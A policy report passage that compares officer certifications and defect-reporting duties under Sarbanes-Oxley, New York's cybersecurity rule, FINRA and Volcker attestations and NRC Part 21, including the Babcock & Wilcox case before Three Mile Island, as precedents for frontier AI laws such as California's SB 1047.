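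The other case involved Magnum Hunter Resources, an oil and gas company that had grown faster than its accounting department. A consultant warned that the overstretched staff created a substantial risk of error, but management decided that the problem fell short of a material weakness and did not tell investors about it. The SEC objected that management had misjudged the problem's severity, and in 2016 the company agreed to pay $250,000. QSGI's chief executive was accused of signing for work he hadn't done, which a regulator can check from records. Magnum Hunter's officers had made a judgement, and the SEC could call it wrong only because accounting has a shared definition of a material weakness.

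### What investors learned from the signatures

Another test of a certificate is whether investors believe it. On 27 June 2002, a month before the Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by 5.30 pm on 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, by Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, used the order as a natural experiment. If investors learned something from the certificates, a company's shares should have risen around the day it certified, and the shares of companies that missed the deadline should have fallen around 15 August. The paper found neither reaction and concluded that investors attached no value to the certificates. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad."

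However, *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same order and reported that the shares of certifying companies did better than expected on average. The paper treats this as evidence that a sworn certificate makes a company's disclosures more credible. Two careful studies disagree about whether the order had any effect, so the effect is probably small or depends on the choice of companies, days and benchmark.

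Haslem's explanation also has an exception in HealthSouth, which filed its false certificate on the day of the SEC's deadline. The market had not yet identified it as one of the bad companies, or at least nobody had exposed the fraud.

More fundamentally, share prices respond to new information, and a certificate that everyone expects provides none. Suppose a finance chief spends three weeks checking the figures because she has to sign, corrects an error and files an accurate report. The signing requirement has made the report more accurate, but the share price may not move. These studies can show whether investors learned anything from the signatures, but not whether officers became more careful.

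*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) compared companies under a voluntary certification system and found that those that chose to certify were less likely to use accounting choices to push up their reported income. This may mean only that honest companies volunteer, since a finance chief with clean accounts has less to fear from signing. When the law requires every company to certify, certification no longer distinguishes the honest ones.

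### Did officers report the weaknesses they had?

Rice and Weber examined whether companies that had corrected their published accounts, and whose original errors came from weak controls, had reported those weaknesses at the time. According to Westland (2018), who reviews this research in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, most restatements came from companies that had claimed their controls were effective. Because the sample includes only companies whose accounts contained errors, it can't show how many clean reports at other companies were also false, but it does show that a clean report gave investors little protection in the cases where they needed it.

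Rice, Weber and a colleague then studied companies that had restated their accounts. They found no evidence that managers or auditors who had kept quiet about a weakness were more likely to be penalised. Shareholder lawsuits and the departure of managers and auditors were more likely at companies that had reported their weaknesses before the restatement, possibly because a reported weakness proves that management knew about it. An officer who understood these odds would have a motive to grade a borderline weakness down, as Magnum Hunter's management did.

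Bedard and Graham found that, in audits of controls under Section 404, outside auditors detected about three-quarters of the deficiencies that companies had not yet repaired. This probably understates what management finds, because it leaves out deficiencies that staff discovered and fixed early in the year. It also leaves out deficiencies that nobody found. Still, auditors found most of the unrepaired deficiencies in the accounting even though officers were already certifying every quarter that they had evaluated their disclosure controls.

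Westland compared auditors' opinions under Section 404 with officers' reports under Section 302 by matching about 59,000 control reports from 3,398 listed companies with 213 publicly reported security breaches at such companies between 2005 and 2015. The auditors' opinions were about three times as informative about breaches as the officers' reports. In his model, an adverse opinion from the auditor was associated with an increase of around 8.5 per cent in the frequency of breaches, while officers' disclosures of material weaknesses had no predictive value.

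Controls over the accounts aren't designed to prevent breaches such as a stolen laptop, though, and companies conceal many breaches. Westland's comparison is suggestive because the auditors and the officers were reporting on the same companies, but it measures their reports against breaches, which neither group was assessing.

### The case for deterrence

Supporters of the Act reply that prosecutions are the wrong measure, because when a finance chief corrects a figure she is afraid to sign for, there is no crime, lawsuit or headline. Smith's threat to resign shows that this fear was real, though he gave in. Peter Henning, a law professor at Wayne State University, told Reuters that the longer sentences for fraud had strongly deterred executives. Michael Oxley, who co-wrote the Act, said in 2012 that nothing approaching Enron or WorldCom had happened since.

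The number of companies correcting their accounts offers some evidence that the certificates worked. It rose as executives cleaned up old reports, peaked at 1,790 in 2006, and then fell to around 790 a year by 2010 and 2011, according to figures from the research firm Audit Analytics quoted by Reuters. The share of auditors' opinions on controls that were adverse fell even faster, from 16.9 per cent in 2004 to 10.3 per cent in 2005 and around 2 per cent by 2009.

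Better controls would produce both declines, but so would less searching for weaknesses. Westland himself says that companies may have become better at convincing their auditors. The PCAOB's rewording of "material weakness" in 2007 may also have reduced the number of adverse opinions. By then, officers' signatures, audits of controls, independent audit committees and inspections of the auditors had all been in place for several years, so the figures can't show which of them caused any improvement.

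John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). Financial reporting seemed to have improved, and people who worked with the Act reported benefits, but the evidence that the Act had caused the improvement was weak. Its direct costs had been large at first, especially for small companies, but had since fallen. Coates and Srinivasan found the research inconclusive on whether the Act did more good than harm. An earlier Cato Institute article was more critical, arguing that existing research gave no reason to expect the Act's governance rules to improve how companies were run.

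Most of the cost of compliance comes from the audits. A 2007 estimate put the average cost of complying with Section 404 at $1.7 million per company a year, whereas a certificate costs little beyond the checking an officer chooses to do before signing. This makes it tempting to rely more on certificates. Cunningham (2025) told a House of Representatives hearing that officer certifications and board oversight should carry more regulatory weight than "audit boilerplate", and called for reassessing the auditor's opinion on controls.

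The SEC's proposal of May 2026 would move in that direction, but the research gives little support for it. Auditors find most of the unrepaired deficiencies, and in Westland's data their opinions carried more information than the officers' reports. If certificates are to replace audits, somebody also has to punish false ones, and the SEC is doing less accounting enforcement. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counted 10 new accounting and auditing cases in 2025, 68 per cent fewer than in 2024 and one-fifth of the yearly average over the previous eight years. The SEC's head of enforcement, Margaret Ryan, said she cared more about the quality and impact of investigations than about their number.

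## New York's yearly cybersecurity certification

New York's Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks, insurers and mortgage lenders, has cited several companies for false cybersecurity certifications. Cybersecurity is more like AI testing than accounting is, because attackers keep changing their methods and nobody can prove that a network is secure. The department also has a role under the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI.

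The department's cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR Part 500, took effect in March 2017. According to the department's slides in Privacy + Security Academy's *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024), it was the first of its kind in the country, and federal and other state regulators later modelled their rules on it. A company must assess its cyber risks at least once a year and base its security programme on the results. It must also have staff or outside testers try to break into its systems every year, and require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password.

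### What the two officers sign

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) established the current form of the filing. A company must send the department either a certification of material compliance for the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment of noncompliance by 15 April each year. Small companies are exempt from many of the security requirements but must still file.

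The company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer (CISO), who runs the security programme, both sign the certification. A chief executive alone could sign in good faith without understanding the technical claims. The CISO may work for an outside contractor, but the company remains responsible for complying.

In a certification, the officers state that the company "materially complied" with the rule during the year. The rule has no equivalent of "based on the officer's knowledge", the phrase that protects an honest officer under Sarbanes-Oxley. The company must have enough data and documents to accurately determine and demonstrate that it complied. These can include reports and certifications from employees and outside vendors, so the rule allows sub-certification.

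In an acknowledgment, the officers state that the company did not materially comply with all of the rule. They must identify every section it failed to meet, describe the nature and extent of each failure, and either give a timetable for fixing the failures or confirm that the company has fixed them. The rule sets no maximum length for the timetable.

Whichever document it files, the company must keep the supporting records for five years. These include a list of all areas, systems and processes that needed material improvement, the fixes made so far, and the plans and dates for the rest. An examiner who doubts a certification can therefore ask for the company's list of weaknesses.

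Before the amendment, a company had no way to report a partial failure in its yearly filing. According to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It*, it could not certify if it had found any noncompliance during the year, however minor or quickly fixed. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS settles cybersecurity regulation matter for 3 million* (2021) notes that the department told such companies not to submit a certification. They could either follow that instruction, leaving an obvious gap in the department's files, or certify falsely.

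Suppose an insurer discovers in June that twelve contractors have been reading company email without a second login step, and fixes the fault within a week. Under the old rule, it could not certify compliance for that year. Now its officers must decide whether the lapse was material, a term the rule doesn't define, and they have no equivalent of the accountants' test for a material weakness. The department counts a material failure lasting just 24 hours as a violation, but the rule doesn't specify how long a failure must last to prevent certification for the year.

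An acknowledgment also carries risk, because the company gives its regulator a signed list of its own violations and the rule does not provide immunity. As with weak accounting controls, admitting a failure may make lawsuits more likely. However, the department must consider a company's good faith, its cooperation and any false information it provided when setting a penalty. An officer choosing between a certification and an acknowledgment has to guess how much credit the department will give for candour.

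### Incidents in 72 hours, weaknesses by April

A company must report certain cybersecurity incidents to the department within 72 hours of determining that they happened, even if they happened at an affiliate or a supplier. An incident qualifies in any of three ways:

- the company has to notify another government or supervisory body about it;
- it has a reasonable likelihood of materially harming an important part of normal operations;
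- it puts ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, into a material part of the company's systems.

The company must keep the department informed as it learns more. If it pays an extortionist, it must notify the department within 24 hours and explain in writing within 30 days why the payment was necessary and what alternatives it considered.

The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation delays the deadline. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies 250000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) therefore advises companies to consider treating an unexplained fault as a possible attack until they have ruled one out.

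A weakness that nobody has yet exploited can be escalated more slowly. The CISO must report material cybersecurity issues to the board or a senior officer in a "timely" way, but there is no fixed deadline. According to JD Supra's *New York raises the bar again*, a senior officer who receives the report is still responsible for passing material issues on to the board. The CISO must also give the board a written report at least once a year, including plans for fixing material inadequacies.

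The department may not learn of a weakness until the company's next yearly filing. If a company's monitoring software stops working in January, the company can wait until April of the following year, about 15 months later, to acknowledge the failure. If an intruder gets in because of that failure and the break-in qualifies as an incident, the company must report it within three days.

### Certificates the department found false

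In April 2021, the brokerage firm National Securities agreed to pay $3 million. After the firm reported a cybersecurity event, the department investigated and found four breaches between 2018 and 2020, two of which the firm had never reported, according to *Brokerage firm agrees to 3 mln deal for New York cybersecurity* (2021). Intruders had entered the email accounts of employees and contractors who handled customers' personal data.

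The firm had certified its compliance for 2018 on time, but it had neither reported an April 2018 breach nor introduced multi-factor authentication or an equivalent approved in writing by its CISO, as the rule required. The firm used more than 60 outside applications that held personal data or connected to its network, and one still lacked multi-factor authentication when the department issued its order, according to JD Supra's *New York DFS Announces Settlement With Insurance Company Under Cybersecurity Regulation*. Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services issues millions of dollars in penalties* reports that the penalty was the largest published under the rule at that time, even though the department praised the firm's "commendable cooperation".

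Residential Mortgage Services, a Maine lender, filed its certificate for 2019 while the department was examining it. Regulation Tomorrow describes the examination, which began in March 2020, as a regular one. Examiners found that the company had never fully investigated a phishing breach, in which an attacker tricks an employee into giving up access. The company had also failed to meet the notification requirements or carry out a comprehensive risk assessment, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Issues Second Enforcement Action Under Cyber Rules* (2021). It paid $1.5 million.

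Two insurers, First Unum and Paul Revere, had certified full compliance although they had not properly introduced multi-factor authentication. Linklaters, in *NYDFS to covered entities take your annual certifications seriously*, thought that many people at large organisations would find the underlying faults understandable, since the companies had taken time to install the system and had misconfigured it. But it thought the New York Department of Financial Services would not tolerate the false certification, because the department wanted the yearly filing to push companies either to install the required controls or to document real plans for closing the gaps.

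The department can penalise a company when its officers are careless, which a prosecutor under Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley can't do. Under the amended rule, the department doesn't have to prove intent to find a violation, though the size of the penalty depends partly on whether the violation was inadvertent, reckless or deliberate. New York's banking law separately allows it to penalise a company for submitting a report with false or misleading information. But the false certificates in these cases came with other violations, so it's unclear how large the penalty for a false certificate alone would be.

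The department settled each of these cases with the company, and law firms' accounts of the settlements mention no charge against the person who signed. The amended rule's penalty factors also concentrate on the company. They include how far the board took part in a violation but do not mention the two officers who must sign.

### Certificates about a process alone

Two other financial certificates require much less of the officer who signs. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision, and an AI overseer proposed in 2026 is modeled on it. Under FINRA Rule 3130, a brokerage's chief executive certifies each year that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, test and modify written compliance policies and supervisory procedures that are reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities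 law and FINRA's rules. The chief executive also certifies that they have met the chief compliance officer at least once in the past 12 months to discuss these processes. A report describing the processes goes to the board and the audit committee.

Under FINRA's notes to the rule, the chief executive's signature certifies only that the processes exist, and it does not by itself make the signer responsible for supervising a line of business. The chief executive does not promise that the firm's brokers obeyed the rules or that its procedures caught those who didn't.

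The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, bars banks from most trading for their own profit and limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Under the version that regulators adopted in 2019, the chief executive of a bank with at least $20 billion in trading assets and liabilities must submit an attestation to the bank's regulator every year. The chief executive attests that the bank has processes to establish, maintain, enforce, review, test and modify its compliance programme in a way reasonably designed to achieve compliance. Unlike FINRA's certificate, this attestation covers enforcement of the programme and goes to the government.

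The bank's chief executive does not promise that no trader broke the ban. Such a promise would be hard to keep, because banks may still buy securities to serve customers, so the same purchase can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. When a bank makes thousands of trades a day, its chief executive can find out whether it reviews and tests its rules, but not what every trader intended.

These certificates are easier to sign truthfully than New York's, and they rule out fewer problems. A brokerage could have email accounts without a second login step and still truthfully certify, under Rule 3130, that it has processes for reviewing its procedures. National Securities' certificate under Part 500 was false because Part 500 requires specific controls.

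### The paperwork objection

Critics of process certificates worry that companies will learn to produce the documents without doing the work, and some evidence from New York supports them. Healthplex, an insurance agent and adjuster, filed its yearly certificates on time, according to Pillsbury's *NYDFS Penalty Cybersecurity Regs*. But an intruder who got into one of its mailboxes had access to more than 100,000 emails, because the company had no policy for deleting old ones. Healthplex took more than four months to report the breach. The department also alleged that the company had not required multi-factor authentication for web access to its email after moving to a new system in 2021, according to Steptoe's *Three key takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex settlement*. Healthplex paid $2 million in August 2025.

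Small firms can also reduce the choice between certifying and acknowledging noncompliance to a checklist. Big I New York's *cyber reg FAQs*, a guide from an insurance agents' association, tells members to complete a checklist of the requirements, then certify if every answer is "yes" and acknowledge noncompliance otherwise. This is a sensible way to find missing controls, but it is little help in judging how well the existing ones work.

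In August 2026, the department reached a $250,000 settlement with a money transmitter, Order Express, after ransomware encrypted just over half of its servers in 2022. The company had reported the attack on time and had carried out a yearly risk assessment. But the department alleged that the assessment did not sufficiently consider the company's own cyber risks or evaluate whether its controls worked, according to National Law Review's *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter*. An officer asked only whether the company had done a yearly risk assessment would have answered yes. The Data Protection Report article estimates the penalty at 3.3 per cent or more of the company's revenue.

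The department usually discovered these failures after a cyberattack. National Securities and Order Express had reported attacks, and the Healthplex case also followed a breach. Only the Residential Mortgage Services case began with a routine examination, and even then the examiners found the problem by checking the company's work rather than from its certificate.

However, the certificate is still useful once someone checks it. A company that has certified compliance can't easily claim later that it thought a requirement didn't apply to it, and the department can compare the certificate with records the company had to keep. The threat of a penalty is also credible. Eight car insurers agreed to pay a total of $19 million in 2025, according to *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*. *Rocket Mortgage pays $6.75M to NYDFS over alleged cybersecurity lapses* (Appel, 2026) reports that Rocket Mortgage and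 Nationstar Mortgage agreed in November 2026 to pay $6.75 million over allegations that they had failed to report incidents promptly and protect customers' data. These settlements show that the department punishes violations it finds, but not that most certificates are accurate, because the department mainly investigates companies where something has already gone wrong.

The certificate works best for requirements that an examiner can verify directly, such as multi-factor authentication. It works less well for the risk assessment, where a company can complete every required step and still miss its main danger. In September 2026, more than nine years after the rule took effect, the department sent companies a letter on how to do these assessments. Mondaq's *New York State Department Of Financial Services Issues New Guidance* lists the recurring faults the department had found, including incomplete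 system inventories, inconsistent methods, and assessments that had no visible effect on a company's controls. The department also advised companies to update their assessments after significant technological developments, such as new frontier AI models. It prescribed no single method, but WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance On Risk Assessments* (2026) predicts that the department's examiners will use the letter as their standard, which would give officers a firmer basis for deciding whether they can sign.

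## Nuclear suppliers' duty to report defects

American nuclear law allows about ten weeks to report a dangerous defect, while a company in New York can wait up to 15 months to tell its regulator about a security weakness that nobody has exploited. In Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress required the directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, operate or supply nuclear facilities to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) immediately when they learn of such a defect. The NRC put this duty into practice in 1977 with Part 21 of Title 10 of the federal regulations.

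Officers who certify accounts or cybersecurity sign on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything is wrong. Under Part 21, an officer has nothing to sign until someone finds a problem. Most of the rule concerns how reports of a problem get from the person who found it to the officer and then to the NRC.

### From a faulty part to the regulator

The NRC's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977) covers basic components, the parts of a nuclear facility on which safety depends. In a power plant, these include whatever keeps the reactor's cooling system intact, shuts the reactor down, or limits the consequences of an accident. Analysis, testing and consulting connected with such parts also count, so a laboratory that tests a safety valve has the same duties as the factory that made it. Firms that sell ordinary catalogue goods are exempt, but whoever checks and accepts a catalogue item for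 use in a safety system becomes responsible for reporting its defects.

A *deviation* is a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract. It becomes a *defect* if an evaluation shows that it could create a *substantial safety hazard*, meaning a loss of safety function that causes a major reduction in the protection of the public. A condition that could contribute to a plant exceeding a safety limit in its licence is also a defect.

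Suppose a manufacturer has sold relays that help to shut down reactors. A technician finds that they stick at a temperature the contract requires them to withstand, and finishes writing this up on Monday, 2 March 2026. The table shows the latest dates allowed by the current text of *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

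| Step | Deadline | Latest date for the relays |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: someone completes the document that first identifies the deviation | Starts the clock | 2 March |
| Evaluation: engineers decide whether it could create a substantial safety hazard | 60 days after discovery | 1 May |
| The firm informs a director or responsible officer | 5 working days after the evaluation | 8 May |
| The officer notifies the NRC by fax or telephone | 2 days after learning of the defect | 10 May |
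| The officer sends a written report | 30 days after learning of the defect | 7 June |

An auditor reporting an illegal act to the SEC also has a deadline in days, but only for the final step. Part 21 sets deadlines for the earlier steps too, and requires firms to evaluate a problem and tell the officer sooner if practicable.

If engineers need more than 60 days to evaluate a deviation, the firm must send the NRC an interim report by day 60, describing the deviation and giving a date when the evaluation will be complete. The rule sets no limit on that date, but the regulator at least learns of the problem while the firm is still unsure how serious it is. If a relay maker can't judge the hazard because it doesn't know how each plant uses its relays, it must tell its customers within five working days of reaching that conclusion, so that they can do the evaluation.

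The written report gives the number and location of the affected parts, the corrective action, who is responsible for it, how long it will take, and any advice to customers. Suppliers must keep a list of their purchasers for ten years, which lets them trace the parts.

Firms must also post the rule, Section 206 and their own reporting procedures in a conspicuous place at work. If posting all of this is impractical, they can post Section 206 and a notice with the name of the person who takes reports and the place where staff can read the rest. A technician can therefore learn whom to tell and that a senior person has a legal duty to act.

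### The officer's personal penalty

A responsible officer is the president, a vice-president or another person with executive authority over the work that the rule covers. The officer may have someone else notify the NRC but remains responsible for the notice. An officer who has actual knowledge that the NRC already has written notice of the defect doesn't have to report it.

A director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty, though some officers fall instead under the NRC's separate rules on deliberate misconduct. According to eCFR's *Civil penalties*, the maximum is $372,240 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. Willful violations can also lead to criminal prosecution.

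An officer whom nobody told about a defect has a defence, as with the criminal penalties under Sarbanes-Oxley. The NRC can still act against some companies, including those that hold or have applied for a licence or a design approval, without proving that anyone knew of the defect.

### Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island

Babcock & Wilcox designed the reactors at Davis-Besse in Ohio and Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its staff reported safety concerns on an internal form, which the licensing department logged and sent out for evaluation. This process could be quick. On 7 April 1978, staff filed a form about the company's analysis of small leaks in the cooling system. The licensing manager judged the concern reportable on 12 April, and the company wrote to the NRC that day. By 25 April, the operators of seven reactors, including both at Three Mile Island, had announced new procedures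 and operating limits. Anderson, an NRC inspector, recorded these dates after visiting the company in September 1979.

He also found a more serious concern that had never reached the form. When a reactor's cooling system leaks, emergency pumps force in water at high pressure. Operators at Davis-Besse stopped this injection during an incident on 24 September 1977 and bypassed it during another on 23 October. The reactor was at only 10 per cent of full power each time. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote a memo on 1 November about the guidance given to operators. On 9 February 1978, Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, warned in another memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, possibly damaging the fuel. Dunn thought the company might not have given operators enough information. He wrote again a week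 later with recommendations, and another manager followed up in August.

Nobody filed the form. On 28 March 1979, more than 13 months after Dunn's warning, operators at Three Mile Island cut back the same kind of cooling-water injection during a leak, and part of the core melted.

At the time, the rule had no deadline for evaluation. Under today's limits, if Dunn's memo had counted as the discovery, the company would have had to finish its evaluation by 10 April 1978 and notify the NRC by 19 April, eleven months before the accident. But the current rule defines discovery as the completion of a document "within the evaluation procedures", so a company could still argue that a memo written outside those procedures did not count.

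A second problem arose in November 1978, when Davis-Besse's operator, Toledo Edison, asked to lower the water level in its steam generators. Babcock & Wilcox engineers could find a formal analysis only for a level of 32 feet, but the plant was using 10 feet. They also found that nobody had formally analysed a small leak with the reactor's main cooling pumps running. The NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*, an investigation report from late 1979, describes internal memos that urged the company to do the analyses but suggested not telling Toledo Edison or the NRC that they were missing.

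The employees told investigators that they had considered the gaps harmless. The engineer who had suggested keeping quiet said he feared that the NRC would demand the analyses at unreasonably short notice and then shut plants down or cut their power. Several of his colleagues relied on assurance from the same person, Dunn, and one manager said it had given him "a warm glow".

Dunn seems to have been right about the question he was asked. In *Babcock & Wilcox Reply to NRC Notice of Noncompliance*, Guilbert (1980), who ran the nuclear division, stated that the company's analysis in January 1979 had confirmed its first judgement about the pumps. He also wrote that when the company studied small leaks more thoroughly that spring and summer, it found a separate danger if the pumps stopped partway through a leak. Nobody had suspected this hazard, and the missing analysis had looked like a technicality.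 The NRC then introduced requirements for all pressurised water reactors, the type that Babcock & Wilcox built, to make sure the pumps stop at the first signs of a small leak.

The NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* of 10 April 1980 cited the poor instructions to operators, the two missing analyses and Babcock & Wilcox's handling of a letter from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a customer concerned about small leaks. The company received the letter on 3 May 1978 but did not reply until 23 January 1979, when it said it had already dealt with the matter. The NRC held that the missing pump analysis was itself a defect, but did not claim that the reactors would have failed.

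The NRC counted 115 days of violation, from 4 December 1978 to the day of the accident. At $5,000 a day this came to $575,000, but the law capped penalties at $25,000 in any 30-day period, which reduced the total to $100,000. On 20 May the company denied every charge but paid, specifying that the money was only for the missing analyses. On 9 July, 29 months after Dunn's warning, the NRC's enforcement director, Stello (1980), accepted the payment and asked for further changes to the company's procedures.

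### Why the rule starts with possible harm

The NRC could penalise Babcock & Wilcox without proving that the missing analyses had hurt anyone, because a defect under Part 21 only has to be something that could create a substantial hazard. A rule that required proof of harm might delay action until after a core had melted. Accountants likewise grade weak controls by the harm they could cause.

Requiring suppliers to report defects also helps, because a supplier can see a pattern across its customers. The incidents at Davis-Besse were relevant to Three Mile Island because both plants had Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the company was well placed to notice this. Firms must state in their purchase contracts that Part 21 applies, so the duty passes down the supply chain. Babcock & Wilcox had weakened this arrangement with a standard clause that told its suppliers to inform the company, which would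 then notify the NRC as required. Anderson objected that this tended to stop suppliers from evaluating defects and reporting them directly.

Even when a supplier has named an officer to receive reports of defects, the two-day deadline starts only once that officer is informed. Under Babcock & Wilcox's procedure, the vice-president who served as responsible officer had to acknowledge each completed evaluation in writing. This left a record of what he knew without requiring him to agree with the engineers' conclusion. The weak point was lower in the company, where an engineer decided whether to fill in the form at all.

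### How many reports, and who can judge them

Babcock & Wilcox's record before the accident suggests that firms afraid of penalties would not bury the regulator in trivial defects by reporting everything. Staff filed about 20 forms a year, and evaluation showed that about one in five was reportable, so the NRC would have heard about roughly four concerns a year from a major reactor designer. One company can't settle the question for the whole industry, but here evaluation kept the numbers small.

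Staff also screened concerns themselves before the formal evaluation. One supervisor said he wanted some documentation of a hazard before filing a form, to avoid wasting time. A licensing engineer who received the supervisor's memo about the pumps told investigators he would have expected a form if the matter had been important. Each could therefore take the other's inaction as a sign that the problem was not serious.

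After the accident, the company widened its definition of a safety concern to anything that "has or may have safety implications", trained all the division's staff in the procedure, and set time limits for evaluations. Guilbert still maintained that a company has to rely on the individual engineer to tell an undefined question from a substantial hazard, and can't ask for "unevaluated suspicions". Stello's office pressed for maximum times in the written procedure, and wanted the company to notify the NRC as soon as a hazard was likely to be reportable. The office worried that funding questions would cause delays, because the company's plan for following up a concern had to identify who would pay.

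Firms can also disagree with the regulator about whether something is a defect. "Major reduction" in protection is a matter of judgement, and 35 years after issuing the rule, the NRC still listed a lack of guidance among the problems to fix in its *Draft Regulatory Basis to Clarify 10 CFR Part 21* (2012). It also found the definition of "basic component" unclear for facilities other than reactors. The first step is fairly clear, though, because an engineer can compare a relay with the specification in its contract. A tester of AI models often has no such specification, so a rule like Part 21 would work best where the developer has written down in advance how staff must run each test.

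The Babcock & Wilcox engineers feared an overreaction partly because they worried that the NRC's staff would not understand the issue as well as Dunn did. A regulator without experts can also miss a warning. Toledo Edison had sent the NRC a report on one of the Davis-Besse incidents in November 1977, 16 months before the Three Mile Island accident. Inspecting suppliers also takes skilled people, and the NRC counted only 13 supplier inspections and three licensing audits in one recent reporting period.

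Firms must keep their evaluations for five years, including those that led to no report, so inspectors can question a decision not to notify. The NRC also publishes *Part 21 Reports*, an index of the reports it has received since 1995. Neither measure would have uncovered a concern that stayed in ordinary memos. The NRC opened its investigation of the missing analyses only after the presidential commission on Three Mile Island had subpoenaed the company's documents.

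## Frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required an officer's signature every year, as in accounting, and reports of failures within days, as in nuclear supply. The bill covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing, along with some expensive modifications of them. According to FastDemocracy, the Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the final text by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Foley & Lardner (2024) report that he highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered, so the veto didn't settle whether an officer should have to sign.

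### What the officer would have signed

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance every year, signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior officer. The developer would also have had to send a statement within 30 days of first releasing a model, or of first using it for anything other than training, testing or legal compliance. A company would therefore have had to file even for a new model that only its own staff used.

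The statement had to contain three things:

- an assessment of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or help to cause, with the outcome of the company's own testing;
- an assessment of the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent those harms even if staff followed it;
- a description of how the signing officer had checked compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the testing behind the statement, and contact details for any third party the company relied on.

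Officers who certify financial reports under Sarbanes-Oxley don't have to describe how they checked what they signed. SB 1047 would have required that description, so an officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to tell the attorney general so or lie. The second item was also unusual because it let an officer admit that the company's precautions might not be enough.

But the officer was also stating that the company had complied with every requirement in the bill's main section, and some of those requirements were much easier to check than others. The safety protocol had to set out its rules objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether staff had followed them. The company also had to record its tests so that third parties could repeat them. An officer could check both requirements from documents.

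The same section barred a company from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An officer who certified compliance was therefore also vouching that the model was acceptably safe.

The bill would have required an outside auditor to examine the developer's compliance every year from 2026. The lead auditor would have had to sign a report with a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company had designated senior people to ensure compliance and given them real power. The bill left the rules for these audits to a state agency, so auditors would have started without anything like the COSO framework that accountants use.

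The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. A slow investigation would therefore have delayed reporting less than it can under New York's cybersecurity rule. The bill defined incidents to include a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A company that released a dangerous model without its required safety review might well have had to report the omission, even if nobody had been hurt.

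### The perjury clause, draft by draft

Early drafts threatened some signers with prosecution for perjury, but the clause moved as legislators rewrote the bill.

The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training began. The developer had to conclude that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, and certify the basis for that conclusion under penalty of perjury. The legislature's summary of that draft also described a yearly compliance certificate signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, but did not attach the perjury penalty to it.

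A later April text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), added "under penalty of perjury" to the summary of the yearly certificate and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". The 5 June version, an early text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept both sworn certificates but now required a developer claiming the exemption to provide only "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability. The draft specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

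The certificate required for the exemption was unusually difficult to give, because the developer had to swear to its grounds for predicting the abilities of a model that did not exist yet. Under a safe harbour in the bill, a developer that got the prediction wrong in good faith would still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

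The exemption had been removed by 3 July. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended that day, required both the yearly certificate and the one due after a model's release to be made under penalty of perjury and sent to a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Six weeks later Wiener removed the perjury penalty, and "certification" became "statement" in the final text.

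### The dispute over perjury

Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, had claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) called this false in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify.

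Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, replied that the legal standard was willfulness, which it described as willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts in question. Its main objection was that officers would have to swear to things that have no exact value, such as the "magnitude" of a harm or the risk that a protocol will fail. An officer would have to choose which risks to include and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for leaving out a dire but unlikely outcome.

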